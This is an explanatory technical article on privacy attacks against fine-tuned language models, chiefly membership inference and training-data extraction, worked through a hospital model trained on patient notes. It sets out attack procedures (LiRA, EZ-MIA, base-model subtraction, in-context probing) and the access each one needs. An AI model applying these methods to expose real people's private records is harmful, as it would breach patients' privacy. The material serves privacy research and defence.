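# Data leakage and model extraction in models adapted from large pretrained models

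## What is two-stage transfer, and what can an attacker take from it?

Two-stage transfer is the usual way to build a machine-learning model for a particular task. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a base model on a very large general dataset, such as text gathered from the web. In the second stage, adaptation, a developer adjusts the base model for the task using a much smaller dataset, producing the adapted model. The second developer often works for a different organisation and often uses private data.

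An adapted model can reveal the data used in either stage (data leakage), and people who can only send it questions may still manage to copy it (model extraction). *A Comprehensive Analysis of Information Leakage in Deep Transfer Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied leakage between the two organisations, treating the second as an attacker curious about the first one's data. Now that many base models are public, much of the concern has shifted to the adaptation data, which *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes as typically more sensitive than the pretraining data.

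### A hospital adapts a public model

Suppose a hospital wants software that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes. It downloads a public language model, which is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights so that the text in the training data becomes more probable. The hospital then trains the model a little further on its own records.

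Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, adapted an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta had released openly, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The adapted model's first diagnosis was right in 54.8% of test cases, up from 48.6% before adaptation. They also prompted the model with the openings of its own training records. Given 50 tokens, the adapted model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 2.29% of cases, and the unadapted model in none. Given 500 tokens, the rates were 28.17% for the adapted model and 7.24% for the unadapted one, whose matches presumably reflect stock phrasing in hospital notes. Across 10,000 outputs, the researchers confirmed 3,192 pieces of protected health information, made up of 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Because the test supplied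 real text from the records, it is better evidence of what the model retained than of what someone without that text could extract.

Real pipelines often have more than two stages. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Med-Llama-3, whose developers had continued pretraining Llama 3 on medical text before any hospital fine-tuned it. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, describes a typical chatbot pipeline in which pretraining is followed by fine-tuning on example answers and then by reinforcement learning guided by human preferences. Each step uses its own dataset, sometimes with a different owner. For the hospital, the base model is the product of every step before its own training.

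### What adaptation changes

The hospital has a choice of methods, and they differ in which numbers it trains and which stay frozen.

Head-only training, the most limited method, updates only the network's last layer, the head, which turns the network's internal description of a note into an answer such as a diagnosis code. The hospital freezes the rest. Full fine-tuning, at the other extreme, updates every weight. For a large model, storage alone is a burden, because full fine-tuning produces a new copy of the model for each task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts one copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, at 350 GB.

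Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the base weights and learns a compact correction to them. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

W = W₀ + BA

In practice, a constant also scales BA. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. The rank r is small, so LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. An attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, and full fine-tuning adjusts all 151 million entries. LoRA with r = 4 trains 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 numbers, one for every 1,536 entries in the original matrix. Doing this for two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers gives about 19 million trained parameters and a file of roughly 35 MB.

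LoRA is common in medical work. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with LoRA at r = 8 in every phase. The Yale model also used LoRA, at r = 64, so training few parameters does not guarantee that a model has retained none of its training records.

Soft prompts are vectors that the hospital trains and places before the input, as if they were extra words. The model's own weights don't change. In GPT-3 each vector holds 12,288 numbers, so 256 vectors hold about 3.1 million numbers. Prefix tuning, a variant, inserts trained vectors at every layer. In-context learning requires no further training. The hospital pastes a few example notes with their correct diagnoses into the prompt each time it uses the model, so the model's input contains those records word for word.

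### What there is to take

An attacker might want the hospital's notes or the pretraining data. The attacker might instead want the adapted model's function (its ability to turn notes into good diagnoses), its parameters, or its prompt, if the prompt is what adapts the model. The base model's identity is also useful. The name "Llama 3" is hardly a secret, but an attacker who learns that the hospital used it knows what to compare the hospital's model with.

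*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) separates attacks that go from model to data from those that go from model to model, and stresses that one kind can help with the other. For example, someone who has copied the hospital's model can search the copy for patient data at leisure.

How far any of this gets depends on what the attacker can see.

| Access | What the attacker sees | How it could arise at the hospital |
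|---|---|---|
| Labels only | The final answer: a diagnosis, or plain text | A web form for clinicians |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model rates each possible token | A programming interface that returns scores |
| Weights | Every parameter | The hospital publishes the model or its LoRA file, or someone steals it |
| Training updates | The changes computed from batches of records | Several hospitals train one model together and exchange updates |

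Training updates do not fit neatly at the top of a ranking of attacker access, because they expose the training process as well as its result. Du and colleagues describe an attack that recovered sentences from such updates. Averaging updates helps somewhat. When Chen and colleagues tried to infer properties of the training data, they found that updates averaged over a batch revealed much less than internal features shared record by record.

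### Membership inference, data extraction, model extraction

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model on records drawn from some population, then flips a coin. On heads the challenger picks a record from the training set, and on tails a fresh record from the same population. The attacker receives the record, may query the model, and guesses whether the record came from the training set. A correct guess can do harm even though the attacker already holds the record. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data from a study of one disease, where knowing that a patient's record was in the training data probably reveals that the patient has the disease.

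Data extraction recovers the content of training records, such as a name, a date or a sentence in a note. Model extraction builds a copy of the model's function or parameters from access to its outputs. A copy can give the same answers without having the same weights. NIST describes this functional equivalence as the realistic aim because exact extraction is generally impossible.

### Scoring a membership attack

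Most membership attacks compute a score for each record from the model's outputs and label every record that scores above a threshold as a member. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attack correctly labels as members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5.

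An invented example shows how the AUC alone can mislead. A tester has 1,000 records that were used in training (members) and 1,000 similar ones that were not (non-members). Attack A gives its highest scores to 200 of the non-members, the next highest to all 1,000 members, and the lowest to the other 800 non-members. A random member outscores a random non-member 80% of the time, so the AUC is 0.80, which looks respectable. But an FPR of 1% allows only 10 wrong accusations, and an attacker who starts with the highest scores uses them all before reaching any members, so the TPR at 1% FPR is zero.

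Attack B ranks 100 members at the very top and orders everyone else at random. Its AUC is 0.55, barely better than random guessing. But the first 100 patients it flags are all members, so their membership is fully exposed. By the time it has wrongly flagged 10 people, it has found about 109 members, a TPR of 10.9%.

If its user tolerates an FPR of 20%, Attack A catches every member, and most of the people it flags in the tester's balanced sample are members. But a real attacker may face a whole city. Among 100,000 residents, of whom 1,000 were patients, the same threshold flags all the patients and 19,800 other people.

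Carlini and colleagues found a real attack that behaves much like A. It treats a low loss (a small error by the model on a record) as a sign of membership. Its predictions were correct 60% of the time against an ordinary image classifier, but its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Even for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions should have been most reliable, only 48% were correct. Carlini and colleagues argued for reporting TPR at a low, fixed FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026), an attack paper, still uses this as a main measure and gives AUC only as a supplement.

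### What differential privacy promises

A test measures the attacks somebody thought to run. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about the training procedure itself, and it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Let M be a training procedure that uses randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

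Including one patient's record can multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1, but only about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, in which case the hospital's model would have come out much the same without that patient.

If S is the set of outcomes that lead an attacker to accuse a certain patient, the inequality limits TPR to at most e^ε × FPR + δ. At an FPR of 1% and ε = 1, no attack can find more than about 2.7% of members (plus δ). At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, and at that FPR the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Actual leakage may still be far lower, but the guarantee no longer ensures it. Large values of ε are still common. NIST gives the example of the 2020 US census, released with ε = 19.61.

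The differential privacy (DP) guarantee covers one record, so a patient with many notes in the dataset gets weaker protection unless the hospital treats all of them as a single unit. It also covers only data that went through the private procedure. If a hospital fine-tunes Llama 3 this way, the guarantee covers the hospital's records but not the data Meta used to pretrain the model. NIST also points out that DP protects training data and gives no guarantee against model extraction.

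### Subtracting the base

The hospital's adapted model is still mostly Llama 3, which anyone can download. When the base model is public, an attacker can subtract it and study only what adaptation changed. Pretraining data are not exposed in this way, because the weights before pretraining are normally random numbers.

An attacker with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compute W − W₀ = BA, which is the entire effect of the hospital's training on that matrix. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) assumes an attacker with this access who looks for data that would have trained the model equally well.

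Output scores can be enough to reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version over ordinary web text, which did not have to be about the fine-tuning topic. They subtracted one model's logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) from the other's and counted which tokens fine-tuning had boosted most often. For a model fine-tuned on invented facts about cake baking and code comments, one cluster of boosted tokens included "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery".

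Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used the subtraction to generate text. At each step they scored the candidate tokens by

(1 + β) log p_adapted − β log p_base

where β sets how strongly to push away from the base. With β = 0 this is ordinary sampling from the adapted model. They tested models fine-tuned on invented facts and graded the recovered details from 1 to 5, a 4 requiring at least two exact facts. Without subtraction, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 1.82. With β = 2 and a looser filter on candidate tokens, it averaged 4.36. A 1-billion-parameter model already averaged 3.71 without subtraction, so the base seems to matter most when the model is large and has plenty else to talk about. These were facts that the fine-tuning documents had been written to teach, however, and a detail that appears in one patient's note is a harder target.

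Subtracting the base model's score also helps with the problem in Attack A. Suppose the 200 non-members at the top of that attack's list were short, formulaic notes that any language model predicts well. The base model also predicts them well, so subtracting its score removes them from the top of the list.

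## How can an outsider tell whether a record was used for fine-tuning?

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it trains on, and most membership attacks look for signs of that drop. But loss also depends on how predictable a record already was. Better attacks mostly improve on earlier ones by separating these two effects more effectively. For adapted language models, recent attacks usually do this by comparing the adapted model with its base model.

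### The loss threshold

For a text x of T tokens, a language model's loss is the average of its surprise at each token:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

The simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues proposed in 2018, labels a record x as a member of the fine-tuning data if the model's loss on it, L(x), falls below a threshold. This requires running the text through the model only once (one forward pass).

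A low loss is poor evidence that a record was used for fine-tuning, because some records are easy to predict even for models that never trained on them. A line such as "patient seen and examined, no acute distress" has a low loss in almost any medical model, including one trained at a different hospital, while a note about a rare drug reaction can keep a fairly high loss even after the model has trained on it. An attacker who flags only the records with the lowest loss therefore collects boilerplate first. On the image classifier of Carlini and colleagues, the loss attack did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. However, the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, so a high loss is decent evidence that a record was not used.

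Several attacks try to correct for difficulty using only the adapted model. One adjusts the loss for the text's size after compression by a general-purpose program. The neighbourhood attack swaps some of the words and checks whether the original has a lower loss than its altered copies. Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, and Min-K%++ also standardises each token's log-probability against the spread of log-probabilities over all possible next tokens. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested all of these on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical exam questions. The plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.600. The compression (0.575) and neighbourhood (0.551) attacks scored lower, and Min-K%++ reached 0.689.

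### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio

Shokri and colleagues introduced an approach in 2017 that takes more computation. The attacker needs notes that resemble the hospital's, and uses them to train several shadow models the way the hospital probably trained its own. The attacker records which notes went into each model, then trains a classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether a note was in its training set. Later researchers used far fewer shadow models and no classifier, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). The paper still treats LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, as the main benchmark.

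LiRA takes one record at a time and estimates how a model would score it with and without having trained on it. For a classifier, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of the available data, so that about half of them include the record x (the IN models) and half do not (the OUT models).
2. Note the confidence p that each shadow model assigns to the correct label of x, and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up just below 1, and this conversion spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
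3. Fit one Gaussian to the IN scores and another to the OUT scores. That takes four numbers, a mean and a variance for each.
4. Compute φ for the target model and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ(x) = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

A large likelihood ratio Λ suggests that the record was used for fine-tuning. The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies using this ratio, because it shows that at a fixed false-positive rate, no test has a higher true-positive rate than a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces a whole model to its score on one record and assumes that the scores are Gaussian.

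An example with invented numbers shows how this method handles easy records. Suppose a hard record's OUT scores average 1 and its IN scores average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target's score is 3.5 (about 97% confidence), that score is e³, or about 20, times as likely if the record was a member. Suppose an easy record has an OUT average of 6.0 and an IN average of 6.2, with the same standard deviations. If the target's score is 6.5 (about 99.8% confidence), the ratio is only 1.08. The loss attack would still rank the easy record as more likely to be a member. At low false-positive rates, Carlini and colleagues' attack found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks did.

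The full version requires a lot of training, including IN models that the attacker can train only after choosing the records to test. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes an "offline" version that needs less training because it uses only OUT models. It computes the probability that a model not trained on x would score x at least as high as the target does, and classifies x as training data if that probability is below the desired FPR.

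RMIA, from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), gets by with fewer shadow models by bringing in other records for comparison. Let z be a random record from the general population. RMIA asks whether x explains the target model θ better than z does:

LR(x, z) = Pr(θ | x) / Pr(θ | z)

Bayes' rule turns this into something an attacker can compute:

LR(x, z) = [p_θ(x) / p̄(x)] ÷ [p_θ(z) / p̄(z)]

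Here p_θ is the target's confidence and p̄ is the average confidence over the reference models. The first bracket measures how much more confident the target is on x than a typical model, and the second does the same for z. The membership score of x is the share of population records z for which LR(x, z) is at least a preset value γ. An average is easier to estimate than a whole bell curve, so a few reference models can be enough.

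### Which attack works best on adapted image classifiers?

Most comparisons of these attacks used models trained from scratch. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) compared them on image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They adapted two networks to three smaller datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain images of everyday objects, and PatchCamelyon, which contains medical images in two classes. They trained only a new head in some models, and small adapters or every weight in others.

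LiRA was the strongest attack in most of these experiments. Attacks with shadow models were generally stronger and steadier than those without. RMIA's results depended on the choice of γ, and an attack that needs only one shadow model was similarly sensitive to one of its settings. Real attackers would have little basis for tuning these settings because they can't check whether their guesses are right. Most attacks also weakened as the number of training examples per class grew.

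On PatchCamelyon with many training examples, however, the inverse Hessian attack did considerably better than LiRA. It uses the model's gradients and the curvature of its loss to estimate the effect of a single record. But it needs the model's weights and every training record except the one in question. An outsider could almost never supply both, though hospital staff auditing their own model could.

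Bai and colleagues also gave LiRA and RMIA an advantage by training the shadow models with the same architecture and settings as the target, on data from the same source. For a classifier with a single trainable layer, an attacker might guess the settings well enough and can certainly train dozens of shadow models. For a large language model, each shadow model requires its own fine-tuning run, and text resembling a private dataset may be hard to find.

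### The base model as an almost free reference

The base model gets around both problems. It already exists, its training did not include the private records (usually, at least), and the attacker can often download it. The score is a subtraction:

S(x) = L_base(x) − L_adapted(x)

As with Attack A, this removes boilerplate from the top of the attacker's list. Ran and colleagues point out that the right base model is easy to find for a published LoRA model, because the LoRA file is useless without it and the accompanying description normally names it.

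In LiRA's terms, the base model is a single OUT model, but a flawed one because, unlike a proper OUT model, it has not trained on other notes from similar hospitals and picked up their vocabulary. The subtraction therefore mixes what the adapted model learned about hospital notes in general with what it retained of this note in particular. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured this mixture on a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on synthetic teaching texts. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.393 per token on members and by 0.331 on non-members, so about 84% of the improvement on members was unrelated to membership.

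With SPV-MIA, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to build a better OUT model without private data. The attacker prompts the adapted model to write text in its own style, then fine-tunes a copy of the base model on that text. The copy should learn the domain but not the individual records. The attacker then compares how the two models' probabilities change across paraphrases of x.

The attack using a self-prompted reference model was the leading method for about two years, but in later tests that reference generally did not improve on the plain base model. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) tried a self-prompted reference in their own attack and got an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.895 using the base model. Ran and colleagues also found that the base model generally worked better than a self-prompted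 model or a shadow model fine-tuned on similar news. They add that the original target models had been trained for 10 epochs (passes over the data), by which point they had overfitted so badly that many attacks would have looked good.

*LoRA-Leak* is a collection of fifteen attacks. Ten are existing methods, including the loss attack with the base model's loss subtracted. The other five are new and apply the same kind of subtraction to other existing attacks. Ran and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune three language models on news classification, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 to 10,000 examples each. They chose conservative settings, stopping after three epochs, when loss on unseen text was still fairly low. The subtraction helped in most cases. For Llama 2 on the exam questions, it raised the AUC of Min-K%++ from 0.689 to 0.775, the highest of any attack on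 that model. One attack based on gradients got slightly worse.

Ran and colleagues set out to test the claim that LoRA makes fine-tuning data immune to membership inference, and an AUC of 0.775 is enough to reject it. But AUC doesn't measure how many members an attacker could identify with confidence. They judged the attacks by AUC on 512 members and 512 non-members, and on a sample that small, a false positive rate of 1% amounts to about five non-members wrongly labeled as members.

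### EZ-MIA: looking where the model is wrong

Ilić and colleagues also used the original pretrained model as their reference, but their attack, EZ-MIA (EZ for "error zone"), measures only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly.

This could help because, at each position, training directly raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. That factor is 0.98 when p is 0.02, but only 0.05 when p is 0.95. The strongest direct effects are therefore on tokens to which the model gives low probability, and only members receive them. In a non-member, the probabilities of the same tokens rise or fall as a side effect of training on other texts. The direct effect is often too weak to make the correct token the model's first choice, so the position still counts as an error even though the token's probability has risen.

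The attack has four steps.

1. Run the text through both models. For each token, compute δ_t = log p_adapted(x_t) − log p_base(x_t), with both probabilities conditional on the preceding text.
2. Keep only the error positions, where the adapted model's most probable token differs from the actual one.
3. Add up the positive δ values to get P, the total upward movement. Add up the sizes of the negative ones to get N, the total downward movement.
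4. Compute EZ = P / N, and label the text a member if EZ exceeds a threshold.

This invented example uses two short notes from the same hospital. The hospital used one for training and held back the other, which opens with a standard phrase that appears in hundreds of training notes. Each cell shows a token's probability under the base model, then under the adapted model.

| Token | Member: base → adapted | δ | Non-member: base → adapted | δ |
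|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (predicted correctly) | 0.60 → 0.66 | +0.10 | 0.05 → 0.80 | +2.77 |
| 2 (predicted correctly) | 0.70 → 0.77 | +0.10 | 0.10 → 0.90 | +2.20 |
| 3 (error) | 0.02 → 0.04 | +0.69 | 0.02 → 0.03 | +0.41 |
| 4 (error) | 0.10 → 0.15 | +0.41 | 0.03 → 0.06 | +0.69 |
| 5 (error) | 0.01 → 0.03 | +1.10 | 0.04 → 0.02 | −0.69 |
| 6 (error) | 0.05 → 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.10 → 0.08 | −0.22 |

Ordinary subtraction averages δ over all six tokens, giving 0.36 for the member and 0.86 for the non-member, so the attacker identifies the wrong note as the member. This happens because the adapted model has learned the standard phrase thoroughly from other notes. EZ-MIA drops tokens 1 and 2. The ratio of P to N is then nearly 10 for the member (2.20 to 0.22) and about 1.2 for the non-member (1.10 to about 0.9).

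The same pattern appears in real data, though less clearly. Ilić and colleagues measured how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the correct token moved up at 69.1% of error positions in members and 51.8% in non-members. Where the model was already right, the figures were 32.1% and 27.8%.

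For the main tests, they fine-tuned each model on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens and held back another 10,000 from the same source. They kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation text, so gross overfitting doesn't explain the results. The table gives the share of members that each attack found.

| Model and data | Allowed FPR | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 1% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
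| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.1% | 1.8% | 14.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, AG News | 1% | 15.8% | 46.7% |

GPT-2 was fully fine-tuned, while Llama 2 was fine-tuned with LoRA, and this difference matters a great deal. Suppose the rates in the 0.1% row held in the earlier city of 100,000 residents, 1,000 of them patients. EZ-MIA would flag 140 patients and 99 other people. SPV-MIA would also flag 99 other people, but only about 18 patients.

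EZ-MIA is also cheap. It needs two forward passes per text and no training, against about 42 passes plus a fine-tuning run for SPV-MIA.

The attack works less well on some datasets. On WikiText with Llama 2, its AUC was slightly below SPV-MIA's, and it found only 9.4% of members at 1% FPR. On the Enron emails, a public archive of one company's correspondence, its AUC reached 0.886 for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it found just 3.3% of members at 1% FPR, so some non-members must have had very high scores. In a separate test on news articles, Ilić and colleagues found that the non-members wrongly flagged as members were mostly short texts (94 tokens on average, against 363 for all non-members) on which the base model happened to do badly. The members that the attack missed were longer than average.

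The method also needs roughly the right base model. In a smaller test with GPT-2-XL, the AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.789 when the reference was DistilGPT-2, a much smaller related model, and to 0.591 when it was a network with random weights. In the same test, the share of error positions where the probability went up gave an AUC of 0.904, slightly better than P / N. The method therefore seems to work mostly because of the direction of the changes, with their size adding little information.

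### Counting instead of averaging

Two other attacks from 2026 rely on counts of this kind. They also compare the adapted model with its base, token by token.

Chen, Du and colleagues began by examining 10 million token-level loss differences. A few were 10 to 100 times the typical fluctuation, and these occurred about as often in non-members as in members. They came from domain vocabulary, like the standard phrase in the invented example, and a single such token can dominate an average. Members and non-members differed most clearly on the tokens where the adapted model did worse than the base, because its performance dropped less on members. EZ-MIA detects the same effect through a smaller N.

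The window-based attack slides a short window along the text and records, at each position, only whether the base model's total loss inside the window is higher than the adapted model's. The score is the share of windows where it is. The attack repeats this for several window lengths and averages the results, because the best length (usually 3 to 10 tokens) varies from text to text. With windows of two tokens, the member in the table above scores five out of five and the non-member three out of five, because the large gains on the standard phrase count for no more than any other gain. Across eleven datasets, the attack found an average of 14.6% of members at 1% FPR, against 5.2% for the best of thirteen earlier attacks. Average AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.839.

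The hard-token attack in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) is closer to EZ-MIA. It picks the tokens to which the adapted model gives the lowest probability, then counts how many of them still get a higher probability from the adapted model than from the base model. This selection is narrower than EZ-MIA's, because a token that differs from the model's first guess can still be fairly probable. The attack would need only the tokens' probabilities to select them, not the model's first guess.

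Jawad and colleagues tested the new attack on clinical notes, so their results are especially relevant to the hospital. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the attack identified 42.5% of the records used for fine-tuning at a 1% false positive rate. Plain comparison with the base model identified 38.8%, so most of the risk in that case came from the attacker's access to the base model. On a second, synthetic set of clinical notes, the new attack had a bigger lead (8.2% against 2.7%) but identified a far smaller share of the records. On film reviews, plain comparison had the higher AUC.

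It is hard to say which of these three attacks is strongest. Jawad and colleagues compared theirs with seven older methods, and Ilić and colleagues compared theirs with five, but neither group included the other's attack or the window-based one. The studies also used different models and texts. The idea the three share, that much of the apparent evidence of membership in an average actually reflects subject matter, is better supported than any ranking of the attacks.

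### In-context probing

The attacks above need a reference model. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid needing one by estimating how much the adapted model still has to learn from a record.

Researchers first tested whether a model responds differently to records used in its fine-tuning (members) and records that weren't (non-members). They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on medical questions and answers, then briefly trained it further on a mixture of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by 0.368 on average for non-members but by only 0.125 for members, which the model had already learned.

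An outsider can't train the hospital's model further but can add text to the prompt, and language models often adapt to examples in a prompt somewhat as they would to training. The attacker therefore measures the log-probability of the record's answer with and without added context. The context might be a similar record from a public dataset, a reworded version of the answer, or the answer itself with some words masked out. The attack tries several contexts and uses the one that raises the log-probability most. If that context helps a lot, the model still had much to learn about the record, which is probably a non-member. Masking worked best when it hid roughly 30% to 70% of the answer. When less is hidden, the context helps members and non-members alike, and when more is hidden, it helps neither.

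Context is only a rough substitute for training. When Lu and colleagues compared the effect of a context with that of a real training step, the rank correlation was 0.547. The attack still did well on the medical data, finding 17.2% of members at 1% FPR. Subtracting the base found 1.8%, and SPV-MIA found 3.4%, even though its reference model was trained on held-out data from the same source.

On news summaries, SPV-MIA still beat in-context probing, 60.2% to 51.8%. The gap was much wider on Pythia, an older model that is worse at learning from its prompt, where SPV-MIA scored 53.1% and in-context probing 14.4%. In-context probing seems to depend on that ability, which is also what makes newer models useful. It was generally more successful on the instruction-tuned version of Llama than on the plain one.

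### Diffusion language models

Everything so far assumes a model that predicts text from left to right. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked words anywhere in a passage, using the text on both sides. An attacker who can choose which words to mask can test the same record in many ways.

However, most masks reveal little about whether a record was used for fine-tuning. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the losses of adapted and base models under 100 random masks per record. The difference between the two losses varied by about 0.10 (one standard deviation) from mask to mask, but differed by only about 0.06 on average between members and non-members, so a single mask can easily miss the membership signal.

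The SAMA attack uses 16 masks, starting with 5% of the tokens hidden and ending with 50%. For each mask, it draws 128 random groups of 10 hidden tokens and counts the groups on which the base model's loss is higher than the fine-tuned model's. It then combines the 16 counts, giving the most weight to the sparsest masks because they are the least noisy. On scientific papers from arXiv, SAMA had an AUC of 0.850 and found 17.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The best earlier attack, a plain comparison with the base model, had an AUC of 0.597 and found 2.3%. On posts from the forum Hacker News, SAMA found only 2.7%. It found 25.9% on computer code from GitHub, but this result is somewhat less reliable because a classifier that looked only at the words in each file, and never at the model, found 15.4%, so the members and non-members in that test must have differed in other ways.

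An attacker with the weights may be able to do better than SAMA. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks using features that track the model's behaviour across masking steps outperform it. However, the paper's version of SAMA used only 4 masks, so the comparison probably understates what the original can do.

### What the attacker has to see

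The attacks make quite different demands.

| Attack | Needed from the adapted model | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Average loss on the record | Nothing |
| LiRA, RMIA | Confidence in the correct answer | Similar data, the training recipe and shadow models |
| Subtracting the base | Average loss on the record | The base model |
| SPV-MIA | Generated text, and probabilities for the record and its paraphrases | The base model and a fine-tuning run |
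| EZ-MIA | Each token's probability, and whether it was the top guess | The base model |
| Window-based, hard-token | Each token's probability | The base model |
| In-context probing | Probability of the answer, with and without added context | Sometimes similar public records or a second model |
| SAMA | Probabilities of hidden tokens, under masks the attacker chooses | The base model |
| Gradient attacks in *LoRA-Leak* | The weights | In some versions, the base model |

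A real attacker also has to set a threshold. Researchers can choose the one that gives a 1% false positive rate because they know which records are non-members. An attacker would need similar records that the hospital certainly didn't use, such as notes written after the model's release.

All the attacks in the table need numerical output from the model for a text that the attacker supplies. An interface that returns probabilities only for the words it generates does not directly provide this, and one that returns only text blocks every attack in the table as published. Researchers disagree about how common suitable access is. In 2025, Ran and colleagues considered it unrealistic for commercial interfaces and assumed instead that the attacker has the weights. The same year, Lu and colleagues listed Gemini and Grok among the services that return token probabilities, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's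 among those that return only text. Software such as vLLM, which many organisations use to run open models themselves, can return the numbers the window-based attack needs. If the hospital publishes its weights or its LoRA file, the attacker can compute all the numbers on their own hardware.

Hiding the probabilities does not fully prevent these attacks, either. An earlier method called PETAL estimates them from text alone. It measures how close in meaning the model's chosen words are to the real ones, then uses a substitute model to learn how such similarities translate into probabilities. Lu and colleagues combined this with in-context probing. The AUC fell only from 0.942 to 0.914 on the medical questions and answers, but from 0.959 to 0.781 on a set of medical instructions. They report no TPR at a low FPR for this setting, so it's unclear how many members an attacker who sees only text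 could identify with confidence.

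## Why do some adapted models leak more than others?

EZ-MIA found a far larger share of the WikiText passages used to fine-tune GPT-2 than of those used to fine-tune Llama 2. The attack and the source of the text were the same, so the difference must come from the models and how they were trained. The possible cause that researchers can describe most exactly is the amount of training data.

### Examples per class

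Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, found that membership inference attacks on image classifiers become less effective as the number of training examples per class, S, increases. The attacker's advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√S. This advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), which is zero for random guessing.

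They derived the rule from a simple classifier. The records in each class are vectors drawn from a normal distribution with true mean m and covariance Σ. Training averages S records from the class to get an estimated mean m̂. The classifier scores a new record x by taking the inner product ⟨x, m̂⟩, which measures how closely x lines up with the class.

Now suppose x was one of the S records. It contributes 1/S of the average, so it raises its own expected score by ⟨x, x − m⟩ / S. The attacker has to spot that rise against the random variation that comes from the other records in the average. That variation has a standard deviation of √(xᵀΣx) / √S. Dividing the rise by the variation gives the strength of the evidence:

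d(x) = (1/√S) · |⟨x, x − m⟩| / √(xᵀΣx)

More data makes the random variation smaller, but it shrinks x's own contribution faster. Scores in this model follow a bell curve exactly, so LiRA is the best possible attack on them. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, its success rate is

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d(x))

When d(x) is small, TPR − FPR is approximately proportional to d(x), and therefore to 1/√S.

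Quadrupling the number of examples per class therefore halves the advantage, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples. Suppose an attack on a model with 100 examples per class has a TPR of 9% at an FPR of 1%, an advantage of 8 percentage points. With 400 examples per class, the advantage should be about 4 points (a TPR of 5%), and with 1,600, about 2 points (a TPR of 3%).

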